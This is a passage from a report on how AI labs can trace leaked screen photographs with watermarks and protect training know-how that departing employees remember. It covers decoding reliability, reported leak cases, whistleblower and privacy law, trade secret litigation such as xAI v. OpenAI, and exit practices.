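Now suppose the logs show that only 20 people opened the page. The expected number of innocent matches falls to 0.02, and a single match has about a 98 percent chance of being the right session, provided that session is among the 20. If the logs missed it, probably nobody on the list will match. The investigators should then look for other ways people could have seen the page, rather than accept a looser match.

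A larger payload reduces coincidences, as long as enough of it is legible:

| Legible characters | Bits | Innocent matches among 5,000 | Innocent matches among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 8 | 40 | 5 in a billion | 2 in 100 billion |

These figures assume the characters are correct. If a mark is too badly damaged, error correction may produce a wrong code that looks valid. A check value, calculated from the code and included in the mark, catches most of these mistakes. With 16 check bits, a random misreading has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The extra bits take up space, so the lab has to make the mark larger or fit fewer copies on the screen.

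Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If investigators try 200 combinations of contrast, sharpening and cropping, the chance that at least one random misreading passes the check is about 0.3 percent. That may be acceptable, but only if they record all 200 attempts and don't present the successful one as if it were the first.

### Whose session and whose camera

Even when investigators can read a code in full, it only identifies the session, and someone other than that session's user may have taken the photo. In the Google case, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California alleges that Samaneh Ghandali photographed her husband's work screen, so a mark would have identified him. That would still have been a useful lead, since prosecutors accuse them both, but in another case a spouse or flatmate could take a picture without the employee knowing.

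The mark in *Screen watermarking for data theft investigation and attribution* likewise gives only a place and time, so the organization has to find out who was there.

The slant of the screen's edges in the photograph shows roughly where the camera was, so investigators can distinguish a picture taken from the user's chair from one taken over a shoulder or through a window. In a meeting room, where the watermark identifies only the presenter, the angle might narrow the suspects to those on one side of the table.

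Everyone on a video call sees the presenter's mark, so if 12 people are watching, a photograph with that mark could show any of at least 12 screens. A lab can have each viewer's computer lay its own mark over the meeting window, so a photograph contains both the presenter's code and the viewer's. Similarly, the Chinese social network Douban used a hidden mark for screenshots in its group chats. According to Global Voices, the mark records the account that took the screenshot, the account that owned the content, and the time.

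If an intruder signs in with a stolen password and photographs the screen, the image will carry the victim's mark. Before questioning the account's owner as a suspect, investigators should check which device opened the session, where it connected from and whether it passed a second identity check. If the engineer was on a flight without internet access when her account opened the recipe in another city, she is probably a victim. Malware on her own laptop is harder to rule out, because the device and location would look normal.

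Someone might also forge a mark to frame a colleague. Investigators can check whether the session the mark identifies displayed that version of the page, with the same font and window layout. A forger who picked a code at random would usually fail this check. The visible and hidden marks should also match, though they may differ in a picture of a video call, which can show two sessions.

A check value that depends on a secret key can stop people from inventing valid codes, but someone could still copy a real one. The easiest person to frame is therefore a colleague who did open the recipe that afternoon, because the logs would support the accusation. The lab needs evidence about the camera or how the picture reached the forum before it can rule out a careful forgery.

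The investigators' report should separate the question of which session displayed the page from the question of who photographed it. It can say that session X displayed the page at 4:12 p.m. on Wednesday and state how reliable that reading is. It should then set out the evidence for who was in front of the screen and who took the photograph.

### Cases in which a mark supposedly caught someone

No one has publicly confirmed that a screen mark identified the person in any of the reported cases below. The best-known story concerns a sale of mooncakes to Alibaba's staff in September 2016. In *When a Screenshot Gets You Caught*, a reposted developer blog post, SpringMeng claims that a hidden watermark in a screenshot of an internal script identified the employee who leaked it.

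The firings in that episode are well documented. *Alibaba fires employees for mooncake fraud* (Liu, 2016) reports that Alibaba confirmed dismissing four employees for obtaining 124 boxes by manipulating the sales system, and Business Standard's *Alibaba fires 4 employees accused of stealing mooncakes* (2016) gives the same figures. But they were fired over the orders, and an online shop has ordinary records of who ordered what. Neither Alibaba nor a news organization appears to have confirmed that a mark in the leaked screenshot identified anyone.

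SpringMeng also describes two cases from 2026, a screenshot traced at the games company NetEase and a photograph of a screen traced at a company the blog calls Zhaomi. The second would be especially relevant to a lab, but no confirmation of either has surfaced, so they are only leads. In a small demonstration on the blog, a hidden mark survived phone photography only intermittently at the default strength but every time at a much higher one. This shows that the method can work, but not that either company used it successfully.

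Tencent's case from July 2026 has better sources. A screenshot of a WeChat project manager's annual bonus of about 3.17 million yuan spread online, and readers noticed an internal Tencent watermark on it, according to 凤凰网's *晒出317万年终奖后，腾讯一员工疑因泄密被辞退，永不录用* (2026). An internal notice said the company had dismissed and blacklisted the manager, surnamed Ye, for sending sensitive information to outsiders. People Matters' *Tencent manager fired after salary slip worth ₹4.4 crore surfaces online*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that three employees had seen the notice.

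Neither account says the watermark identified him, and Tencent may not have needed it. The picture showed his own bonus, split into cash and shares, and a payroll search for those amounts would probably have found him. Asia Business Daily's *Wanted to Show Off $684,000 Bonus* says he shared the image on social media himself, whereas the notice says he sent information to other people and it then reached an outside platform. If the notice is right, a watermark would identify the session that displayed the bonus but not the person who posted the image.

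An earlier Alibaba case definitely involved marks, but they may not have helped identify the leakers. In August 2021 the company dismissed ten employees for publicizing a colleague's internal post that accused a manager of rape. Their offenses included removing the watermarks with their IDs from screenshots and sharing them, according to people who spoke to Liu and Huang (2021, *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations*). The article doesn't explain how Alibaba found them. Access logs alone might not have narrowed the search much, because the forum was open to 250,000 Alibaba employees and many at its affiliate Ant Group. The company could have used a second, hidden mark or received a tip from a colleague.

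Some leakers don't need to be traced, but identifying a leaker doesn't guarantee that a company can recover its losses. A new employee at a Shanghai company used her own social media account to post a blurred 35-second recording of a client meeting about an unreleased game. She deleted it after about three minutes and more than 300 views. The company sought 500,000 yuan, but the court awarded 18,000, partly because the company hadn't taken adequate measures to protect the secret, as 凤凰网's *员工入职20天，开会时录屏发布《XX高糊版》泄密，公司索赔50万* (2026) reports.

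Companies may have successful cases they haven't disclosed, since other employees would learn from the publicity how the marks work. But a lab considering a product should ask the vendor for a client willing to describe, even privately, what investigators learned from the mark and what they already knew from the logs.

### Images that never surface

An investigation can begin only if someone at the lab can see the leaked photograph. If a rival copies the recipe into its own documents and deletes the picture, or a state intelligence service keeps the picture to itself for years, the lab has nothing to decode.

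Suppose, for illustration, that the lab eventually obtains 10 percent of photographs and uses the mark to identify the right session in 86 percent of those, the success rate in the earlier acceptance test. It then traces 8.6 percent of all photographs. Better decoding can't help much when most photographs stay private, since even a perfect decoder would raise this share only to 10 percent.

A picture may surface long after it was taken, for example when police search a phone or a court orders a competitor to hand over documents. It's useful only if the lab still has the session log, which is an argument for keeping a minimal version for several years.

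The pictures that surface quickly are mostly ones that somebody wanted the public to see, so a tracing system is much better at finding a newspaper's source than at finding a spy. The leaked material became public in the Winner, Tencent and 2021 Alibaba cases. In the Google case, prosecutors describe photographs opened on a personal device in Iran and mention no public copy.

### Whistleblowers and journalists' sources

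Employers can reasonably want to trace leaked images. Digimarc's *Tracing and preventing insider-leaked screenshots of sensitive information* describes how authorized users at an unnamed technology company photographed release dates and promotion details, which then appeared on social media and news sites. It reports that people have attributed multimillion-dollar losses to single leaks. That figure comes from a company that sells watermarking, but a leaked training recipe could easily cost a lab that much. A legible watermark can also spare innocent staff, because without one the lab may have to question all 20 people who opened the page.

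Critics worry about what else a company will use the marks for. According to 404 Media's *Following Layoffs, Automattic Employees Discover Leak-Catching Watermarks*, employees at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, noticed nearly invisible patterns, unique to each person, on internal discussion pages. The chief executive had earlier threatened to dismiss anyone who spoke to the press. One employee told the outlet, "Can't help but feel even more paranoid now." The marks may therefore have discouraged people from talking, though 404 Media doesn't report that they identified anyone.

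The 2021 Alibaba leak shows what could be lost through such silence. The woman had posted her account after two weeks of complaints that she said had achieved nothing. Once it became public, Alibaba dismissed the manager, accepted two executives' resignations and set up a harassment hotline. It then fired the ten people who had spread the post and, later that year, the woman herself, according to Fortune's *Alibaba fires the employee who accused her manager of sexual assault* (2021).

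Leak investigations can also reach beyond a company's own staff. In 2022, ByteDance employees looking for journalists' sources obtained the IP addresses and other data of two reporters through their TikTok accounts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not disclosures to the press.

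The Act also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a report includes a marked screenshot, anyone with the decoder and the session log can identify whose session it came from. The lab should therefore keep the decoder and the log away from the people who run the channel, and prohibit tracing anything that arrives through it.

California's general whistleblower law covers many more employees who report violations of law to the government or to a superior, but it has an exception for trade secret information. Federal trade secret law partly fills this gap by giving people immunity for confidentially disclosing a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers either.

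The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. Since August 2, 2026, it has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It might also protect them if they go public, provided they first reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It doesn't protect someone who committed a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

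Laws that protect journalists offer sources little help against a watermark. In 2006 a California appeals court refused to let Apple force websites to reveal who had leaked its product plans. But a company that can read a watermark in the published picture doesn't need the journalist's cooperation, so it can identify the source without a judge considering the source's interests first.

A lab can reduce this danger by marking training recipes and other valuable insights, but leaving most pages about pay, complaints or company policy unmarked. It could also require a lawyer who doesn't report to the managers concerned to approve each trace, after considering whether the image shows possible wrongdoing. This would delay an urgent investigation by perhaps a few hours, which seems acceptable.

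### Rules on monitoring staff

A session code that the lab can link to an employee is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer needs a lawful basis for the marks and logs, must tell staff what it collects and why, and can't keep the records longer than it needs them. Consent is usually a weak basis because employees can't easily refuse, so most employers would have to rely on their legitimate interest in protecting secrets and show that it outweighs the effect on staff. They would probably also need a formal assessment of the privacy risks. The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a person should properly review a decoder's match before the employer dismisses anyone because of it.

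The European Court of Human Rights has ruled both ways on secret monitoring at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it found that the national courts had failed to protect a man whose employer read his messages, partly because they hadn't established whether he had received proper advance notice. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket that had suffered large losses and reasonably suspected its staff. A lab can avoid much of this legal uncertainty by telling employees that its screens carry hidden identifying marks, without explaining how the marks work.

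EU countries may add their own requirements. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behavior. A lab with a Berlin office would probably need the council's agreement before turning on the marks there.

California's consumer privacy law has fully covered employees' data since 2023. Large employers must give employees notice when or before they collect their data, and the collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Investigators in California also generally need everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, including the interview at the end of the procedure. From January 2027, companies covered by the privacy law will also have to give notice before using automated technology that replaces human judgment in a decision to dismiss someone.

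## Handling knowledge that leaves in an employee's memory

Suppose an engineer takes no pictures or notes, returns her laptop and joins a rival. She still knows how the training recipe works and why her team chose it. Investigators have no image to decode or text to compare, and the law lets her use much of what she knows.

### What people remember

Experts remember material from their own field far better than beginners do, as long as it makes sense. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and could then put back about 16 of some 25 pieces, while a beginner could put back about four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. In 1981, Katherine McKeithen and colleagues likewise found that experienced programmers recalled more of a working program than beginners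 did, but not more of one with its lines shuffled.

The usual explanation is that the master sees a few familiar groups instead of 25 separate pieces. The engineer probably reads a training recipe similarly. She already knows the standard parts, so she has to remember only the lines that differ, which were 30 of 300 in the earlier example.

People also remember meaning longer than wording. Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 that after less than half a minute of further speech, listeners usually missed a change in a sentence's wording but still noticed a change in its meaning. Employees are therefore much better at remembering an idea, the reason behind it and how an approach failed than at remembering long code or an exact table of numbers.

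An engineer who remembers a recipe's settings only roughly can still help a rival. Suppose the recipe has three settings that affect each other, and the rival would consider eight values for each, giving 8³ = 512 combinations. If the engineer remembers each setting to within one step either way, at most 3³ = 27 combinations remain. Real labs search more efficiently than by trying every combination, so they would save less.

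These experiments tested people seconds or minutes after they saw something. They show what kind of detail people remember, but not how much a researcher retains after a year of daily work. AI tools could increase how much a researcher retains. *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, warns that an employee can ask a company's AI assistant to explain a proprietary process without opening a document. A one-page summary is also much easier to memorize than the 50 pages it summarizes.

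### What a rival gains from knowing

Suppose a rival has ten plausible ways to fix a training problem, only one works, and each takes three weeks to test. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it needs 5.5 tests on average, or about 16 weeks. If the engineer says which one works, it needs three weeks. If she remembers only five that failed, the average falls to three tests, or nine weeks, which still saves the rival nearly two months. If the rival would otherwise test all ten at once, her knowledge would save it computing power instead of time.

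A former employee can help a rival without describing any method. A rival that would normally give up after three failures has a 30 percent chance of finding the answer. If it learns from her that another lab solved the problem, it has a good reason to keep going.

### From one job to the next

Some people pass on secrets deliberately, for money from a new employer or a foreign government, or to impress new colleagues. Others may do it without noticing. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had small groups take turns naming things such as sports and musical instruments. When participants later tried to list their own answers or think of new ones, several percent of what they gave had come from someone else in the group. An engineer who suggests her former employer's learning-rate schedule at a new job may similarly believe she has just thought of it, or that everyone in the field uses it.

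A third possibility is elicitation, in which someone steers an ordinary conversation toward a secret. At a conference dinner, for example, a stranger might remark that a certain method never works on large models. An engineer who knows better corrects him to defend her field, without realizing she has revealed that her lab tried the method at scale and that it worked. Flattery and pretending to already know the answer can also draw out secrets.

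Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference talks and social events among the major risks that technical controls alone can't address. In experiments by the Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and his colleagues, mock informants tended to underestimate how much new information they had given an interviewer who acted as if he already knew the story.

A lab can train staff to give the same answer to every guess about unreleased work, whether the guess is right or wrong. An engineer who laughs off the wrong guesses but goes quiet at the right one has confirmed it. The lab should also make it easy and safe to report a strange conversation, since people who fear punishment will probably keep quiet about a slip.

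### What the federal statutes cover

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime. It covers anyone who, without authorization, "copies, duplicates, sketches, draws, photographs" or downloads a secret, among other acts. Photographing a secret document or copying its diagrams into a notebook therefore counts as theft under the Act if the person intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows the owner will be harmed.

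The list includes "communicates" and "conveys" but not memorizing. If the engineer's job requires her to read the recipe, remembering it is not a crime, but telling a rival could be.

That depends on whether a secret that exists only in her head still counts as a trade secret. The act's definition covers information "whether tangible or intangible, and whether or how stored", then lists physical, electronic, graphic, photographic and written records. This wording seems to cover memorized information, because "whether" would have little purpose if the information had to be recorded, and "intangible" also supports that reading. A defendant could still argue that the list of media limits the definition to recorded information. The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others don't know it. The act's Senate sponsors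 said they didn't intend it to apply to people who use knowledge and skills they developed lawfully.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue under the same definition, but an injunction under the Act can't simply stop someone from taking a new job. Any conditions on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "not merely on the information the person knows". A lab that can show only that its former engineer remembers its secrets therefore has a weak case for a federal injunction.

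### Memorized secrets and ordinary skill

State courts have been more explicit about memory. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), employees of a Washington insurance agency moved to a competitor and solicited their old clients. The trial court awarded no damages for those they solicited from memory. Washington's Supreme Court disagreed, holding that it makes no difference whether someone wrote a secret down or memorized it.

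*Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008) reached the same result in Ohio. A pension analyst with no non-compete agreement set up his own business and signed 15 of his former employer's clients, whose details he remembered. The state's Supreme Court upheld an award of $25,973 against him.

Both rulings concern client information, so they are easier to apply than a case about research would be, because a court can compare two client lists. A training technique can't easily be separated from the judgment of the person who learned to use it, and American courts generally let employees take their general skill, knowledge and experience with them.

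For example, it is public knowledge that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training can prevent instability. An engineer's ability to tell from a graph that a run is going wrong is skill, even if she acquired it at the lab's expense. An unpublished schedule that her team found after 200 experiments could be a secret. Her feeling that such schedules usually need a longer warm-up might be any of the three, depending on where it came from and how specific it is.

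Knowledge of failed experiments can also be a trade secret. Under the official commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, the definition covers expensive research proving that a process won't work. This protection is difficult to enforce against a former employee, because a judge could hardly order her to repeat a failed experiment, and her decision not to run one leaves no evidence.

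### Can a court keep someone out of a new job?

Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a former employer may argue that a departing employee will inevitably use its secrets, however honest she is, because her new job is so similar. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager, knew the company's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year and left for Quaker, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new post for about five months. The judges reasoned that he would rely on PepsiCo's secrets unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". His lack of candor about the move also counted against him.

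The plans in that case would soon be out of date, so a delay of a few months protected much of their value. A compact training technique might stay useful for longer, or a rival might rediscover it in weeks, and a judge would have trouble predicting which.

California's courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a sales executive had left one lock maker for another. The court thought the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a ban on competing (Tishler, 2026, *XAI V. OpenAI*). An employer in California has to show that someone actually took, disclosed or used a secret, or is threatening to. This matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based in the state.

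California also voids nearly all agreements that bar people from working for a competitor after they leave. Since 2024 it has applied this rule to contracts signed in other states too. A lab in San Francisco can forbid the engineer to disclose the recipe, but it generally can't make her wait a year before joining a rival across town.

British employers have more options. Courts there enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. A contract can also require a long notice period and let the employer put the person on garden leave, during which they stay home on full pay but remain an employee and can't start another job. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was preventing some of its British AI staff from joining rivals for up to a year while paying them.

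Garden leave helps most with secrets that don't last. If a rival would discover a technique by itself in nine months, an engineer who joins it after six months of leave can save it at most three. If the rival would never have found the technique, garden leave just postpones the loss. It also keeps an able researcher idle, and some people may refuse to sign a contract that includes it.

### What AI companies have had to prove

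In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices for examination and return anything on paper. It also barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor, or discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. That condition works for files, but nobody can confirm that a memory has been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li.

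xAI also sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI within a short period. It alleged that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in February 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged the copying or received anything. She then refused a six-month pause to gather evidence, since xAI should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

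The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. His slides allegedly described xAI's training recipes, which methods had worked best and what problems the company had run into. This is just the sort of knowledge that people remember well. In June, Lin dismissed the case without another chance to amend. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* gives several reasons:

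- Asking candidates about past work is routine, and doesn't amount to asking for secrets.
- xAI hadn't filed the slides or shown how much detail Li went into, so OpenAI's engineers might not have recognized a secret.
- The first slide was marked "confidential", but the label didn't name xAI. It could have referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment process quiet.
- Li had refused to answer questions about sharing secrets, citing his right against self-incrimination. Even if that suggested he had shared some, it couldn't show what OpenAI knew.
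- Merely hearing a secret isn't "acquisition" under the federal act, which requires active conduct.

The last point leaves former employers in a difficult position, because a company can ask a candidate to present a recent project and listen to whatever she chooses to reveal. To hold the company liable, her old lab would have to show that it sought the secret or later used or disclosed it, and that it knew or should have known what it had.

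xAI's early success against Li also hurt its case against OpenAI. As Tishler points out, he never started work there, so nobody could infer that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. In June 2026 xAI's suit against Li was still pending, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

A plaintiff who gets past the first stage still has to prove use, and outsiders can't see inside a rival's training pipeline. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests borrowing the approach from *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars. An expert testified that the defendants couldn't have independently built what they demonstrated ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. The defendants had also put their radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

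Speed is weaker evidence at an AI lab, as Beck Reed Riden acknowledges, because the whole industry is progressing rapidly. A peculiar detail, such as a setting that both labs use and neither can justify, would be more convincing, but a researcher who works from memory is likely to drop such details.

A federal court in New York took a different approach in a suit by the software company Palantir against three people who had moved to Percepta, an AI startup. One of them, Joanna Cohen, opened 62 documents in a sales library in the three days around her resignation, more than she had opened in the previous four months. She sent herself files, which set off an alert, and photographed work material with her phone. Judge Oetken's *Opinion and Order*, from February 2026, cites her deposition as evidence of the photographs.

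Judge Oetken granted a preliminary injunction against Cohen over confidentiality, although he found no evidence that Percepta had any Palantir material. He relied on the risk that someone who had already disregarded her obligations would do so again, rather than on inevitable disclosure, which would have been hard to establish because it requires the old and new jobs to be nearly identical. The photographs and downloads therefore gave Palantir a stronger case than her knowledge could have.

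The judge refused to enforce the non-competes of Cohen and a second defendant, which barred them from similar work at any "similar" company. Because Palantir has customers in nearly every industry, that restriction could have covered almost any AI company. When the judge asked what jobs the two could do at Percepta, Palantir could suggest only janitor and chief operating officer.

Apple's suit against OpenAI and two former Apple employees, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware rather than AI research but raises the same question about memory. According to PPC Land, Apple says OpenAI now works with more than 400 former Apple staff and argues that hiring them doesn't entitle OpenAI to use what they retained. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of people is legal in California, but that using documents they took would be a problem (*Apple sues OpenAI, two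 former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). OpenAI argues that its innocent explanation is at least as plausible as Apple's. Apple replies that a case should proceed when both explanations are plausible. Lin, by contrast, had required xAI to rule out the obvious innocent explanations. MacRumors (2026) reported that a judge would hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on October 1.

| Dispute | Evidence besides memory | Latest known status |
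|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Alleged copying of source code | Pending in June 2026 |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Alleged copying by two engineers; an interview presentation | Dismissed in June 2026 without leave to amend |
| Palantir v. Jain | Downloads and phone photographs by one defendant | Preliminary injunction in February 2026, but no ban on working at Percepta |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Alleged taking of documents | Motion to dismiss set for hearing on October 1, 2026 |

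None of the plaintiffs in these four disputes based their claims on memorized information alone. This is more likely because companies seldom learn of such cases, or because their lawyers advise against suing, than because such cases are rare.

### Before and after someone leaves

A confidentiality agreement is more useful if a former employee can tell what it covers. PPC Land reports that Li's agreement with xAI covered "ideas" and "processes" as well as files. An engineer can't tell from words that broad whether she may discuss warm-up schedules. A lab could instead list categories, such as unpublished training settings, results of failed experiments and plans for unreleased models, and explicitly exclude public methods and general skill.

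Quinn Emanuel adds that some companies' agreements now cover personal AI accounts and the export of an assistant's stored memory, which could hold a summary of months of work. The agreement should also include the federal notice of whistleblower immunity, because an employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the 2016 act.

Outside California, courts are more likely to enforce a non-compete if it names the few rivals and kinds of work that matter. Oetken contrasted Palantir's non-compete with an IBM agreement that covered only competitors of the divisions where the employee had worked in his last two years.

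The lab should move an engineer off sensitive projects and close her access to them on the day she gives notice. The engineer accused in the Nanya case could still sign in for weeks after resigning. But cutting off access only prevents her from learning more, and even a prompt cutoff can come too late, since Cohen sent herself files on the day she resigned.

Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, recommend extra safeguards for valuable employees who are interviewing elsewhere or selling their shares. This could backfire, since many people do these things and then stay, and researchers who lose interesting work whenever they talk to a recruiter will hide the conversations. It may be better to agree on an early move to less sensitive work with those who say they want to leave. If a lab's methods become three times as efficient each year, the current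 recipe is about 1.7 (√3) times as efficient as one an engineer last saw six months ago.

The exit interview should deal with knowledge as well as equipment:

1. Ask about notes, photographs, personal devices and AI accounts, and arrange the return or deletion of anything confidential.
2. Go through her projects and say which topics remain secret. Name the topics without describing the methods, or the list itself becomes a summary worth stealing.
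3. Say what she is free to use, so that she doesn't dismiss the whole conversation as unreasonable.
4. Ask what she will be doing next, while accepting that she may not answer.
5. Give her a contact for later questions, such as whether a conference talk would reveal something.
6. Ask her to sign a statement that she has returned everything. She can't truthfully sign that she has forgotten it.

No study appears to have tested whether such interviews reduce leaks. They are very unlikely to stop someone who has already decided to sell a secret, but they could help prevent unthinking reuse by people who don't know what they must keep secret. A clear warning may also help the lab in court by showing that the employee knew.

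The new employer also has reasons to be careful, because a lawsuit can expose its own research to a rival's lawyers, and another organization's secrets may be hard to remove from a model trained on them. It can tell candidates in writing not to reveal confidential work, ask them to present published research, and check their slides before an interview. If a candidate starts describing an unreleased method, the interviewer should stop her and record what happened. Counihan and colleagues also recommend having new hires certify that they hold none of a former employer's confidential information.

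When an employee changes labs, her new employer could assign her for a few months to a problem that doesn't closely match her last one. A lab in a hurry may not do this, because it would lose the use of some of the expertise it hired her for. The new employer should also keep dated records of experiments, including those from before she arrived, because they are the best evidence that it developed a method independently.

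Rival labs shouldn't agree not to hire each other's researchers. The US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over such agreements in 2010, and the companies settled.

### What mobility is worth

Measures to protect knowledge that employees remember have to leave room for them to change jobs, which benefits others too. Michigan accidentally lifted its ban on non-competes in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that job moves among inventors there then fell by about 8 percent relative to those in states that continued to restrict non-competes.

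Invention seems to fall when fewer employees change jobs. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei compared changes in state law and found that a typical increase in the enforceability of non-competes reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company that can't keep its staff may patent ideas it would otherwise have kept secret. But the researchers found that the drop wasn't limited to low-value patents, so a shift between secrecy and patenting is less likely to explain the whole effect.

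The evidence on non-competes is mixed. Jessica Jeffers found that stronger non-competes led established companies in knowledge-intensive industries to invest more, although fewer new companies started. A lab may similarly be more willing to pay for a long, expensive research project if its staff can't immediately take the results to a competitor.

These studies cover ordinary industries, and none measures the harm from a dangerous capability spreading. They are still a good reason not to bind every researcher to a one-year non-compete. A lab also gains from mobility whenever it hires, and the people who join bring judgment and safety practices that it may lack. Where the law allows, a lab could limit paid leave to a few months and to the handful of people who know its newest and most valuable methods, and let everyone else go straight to their next job.
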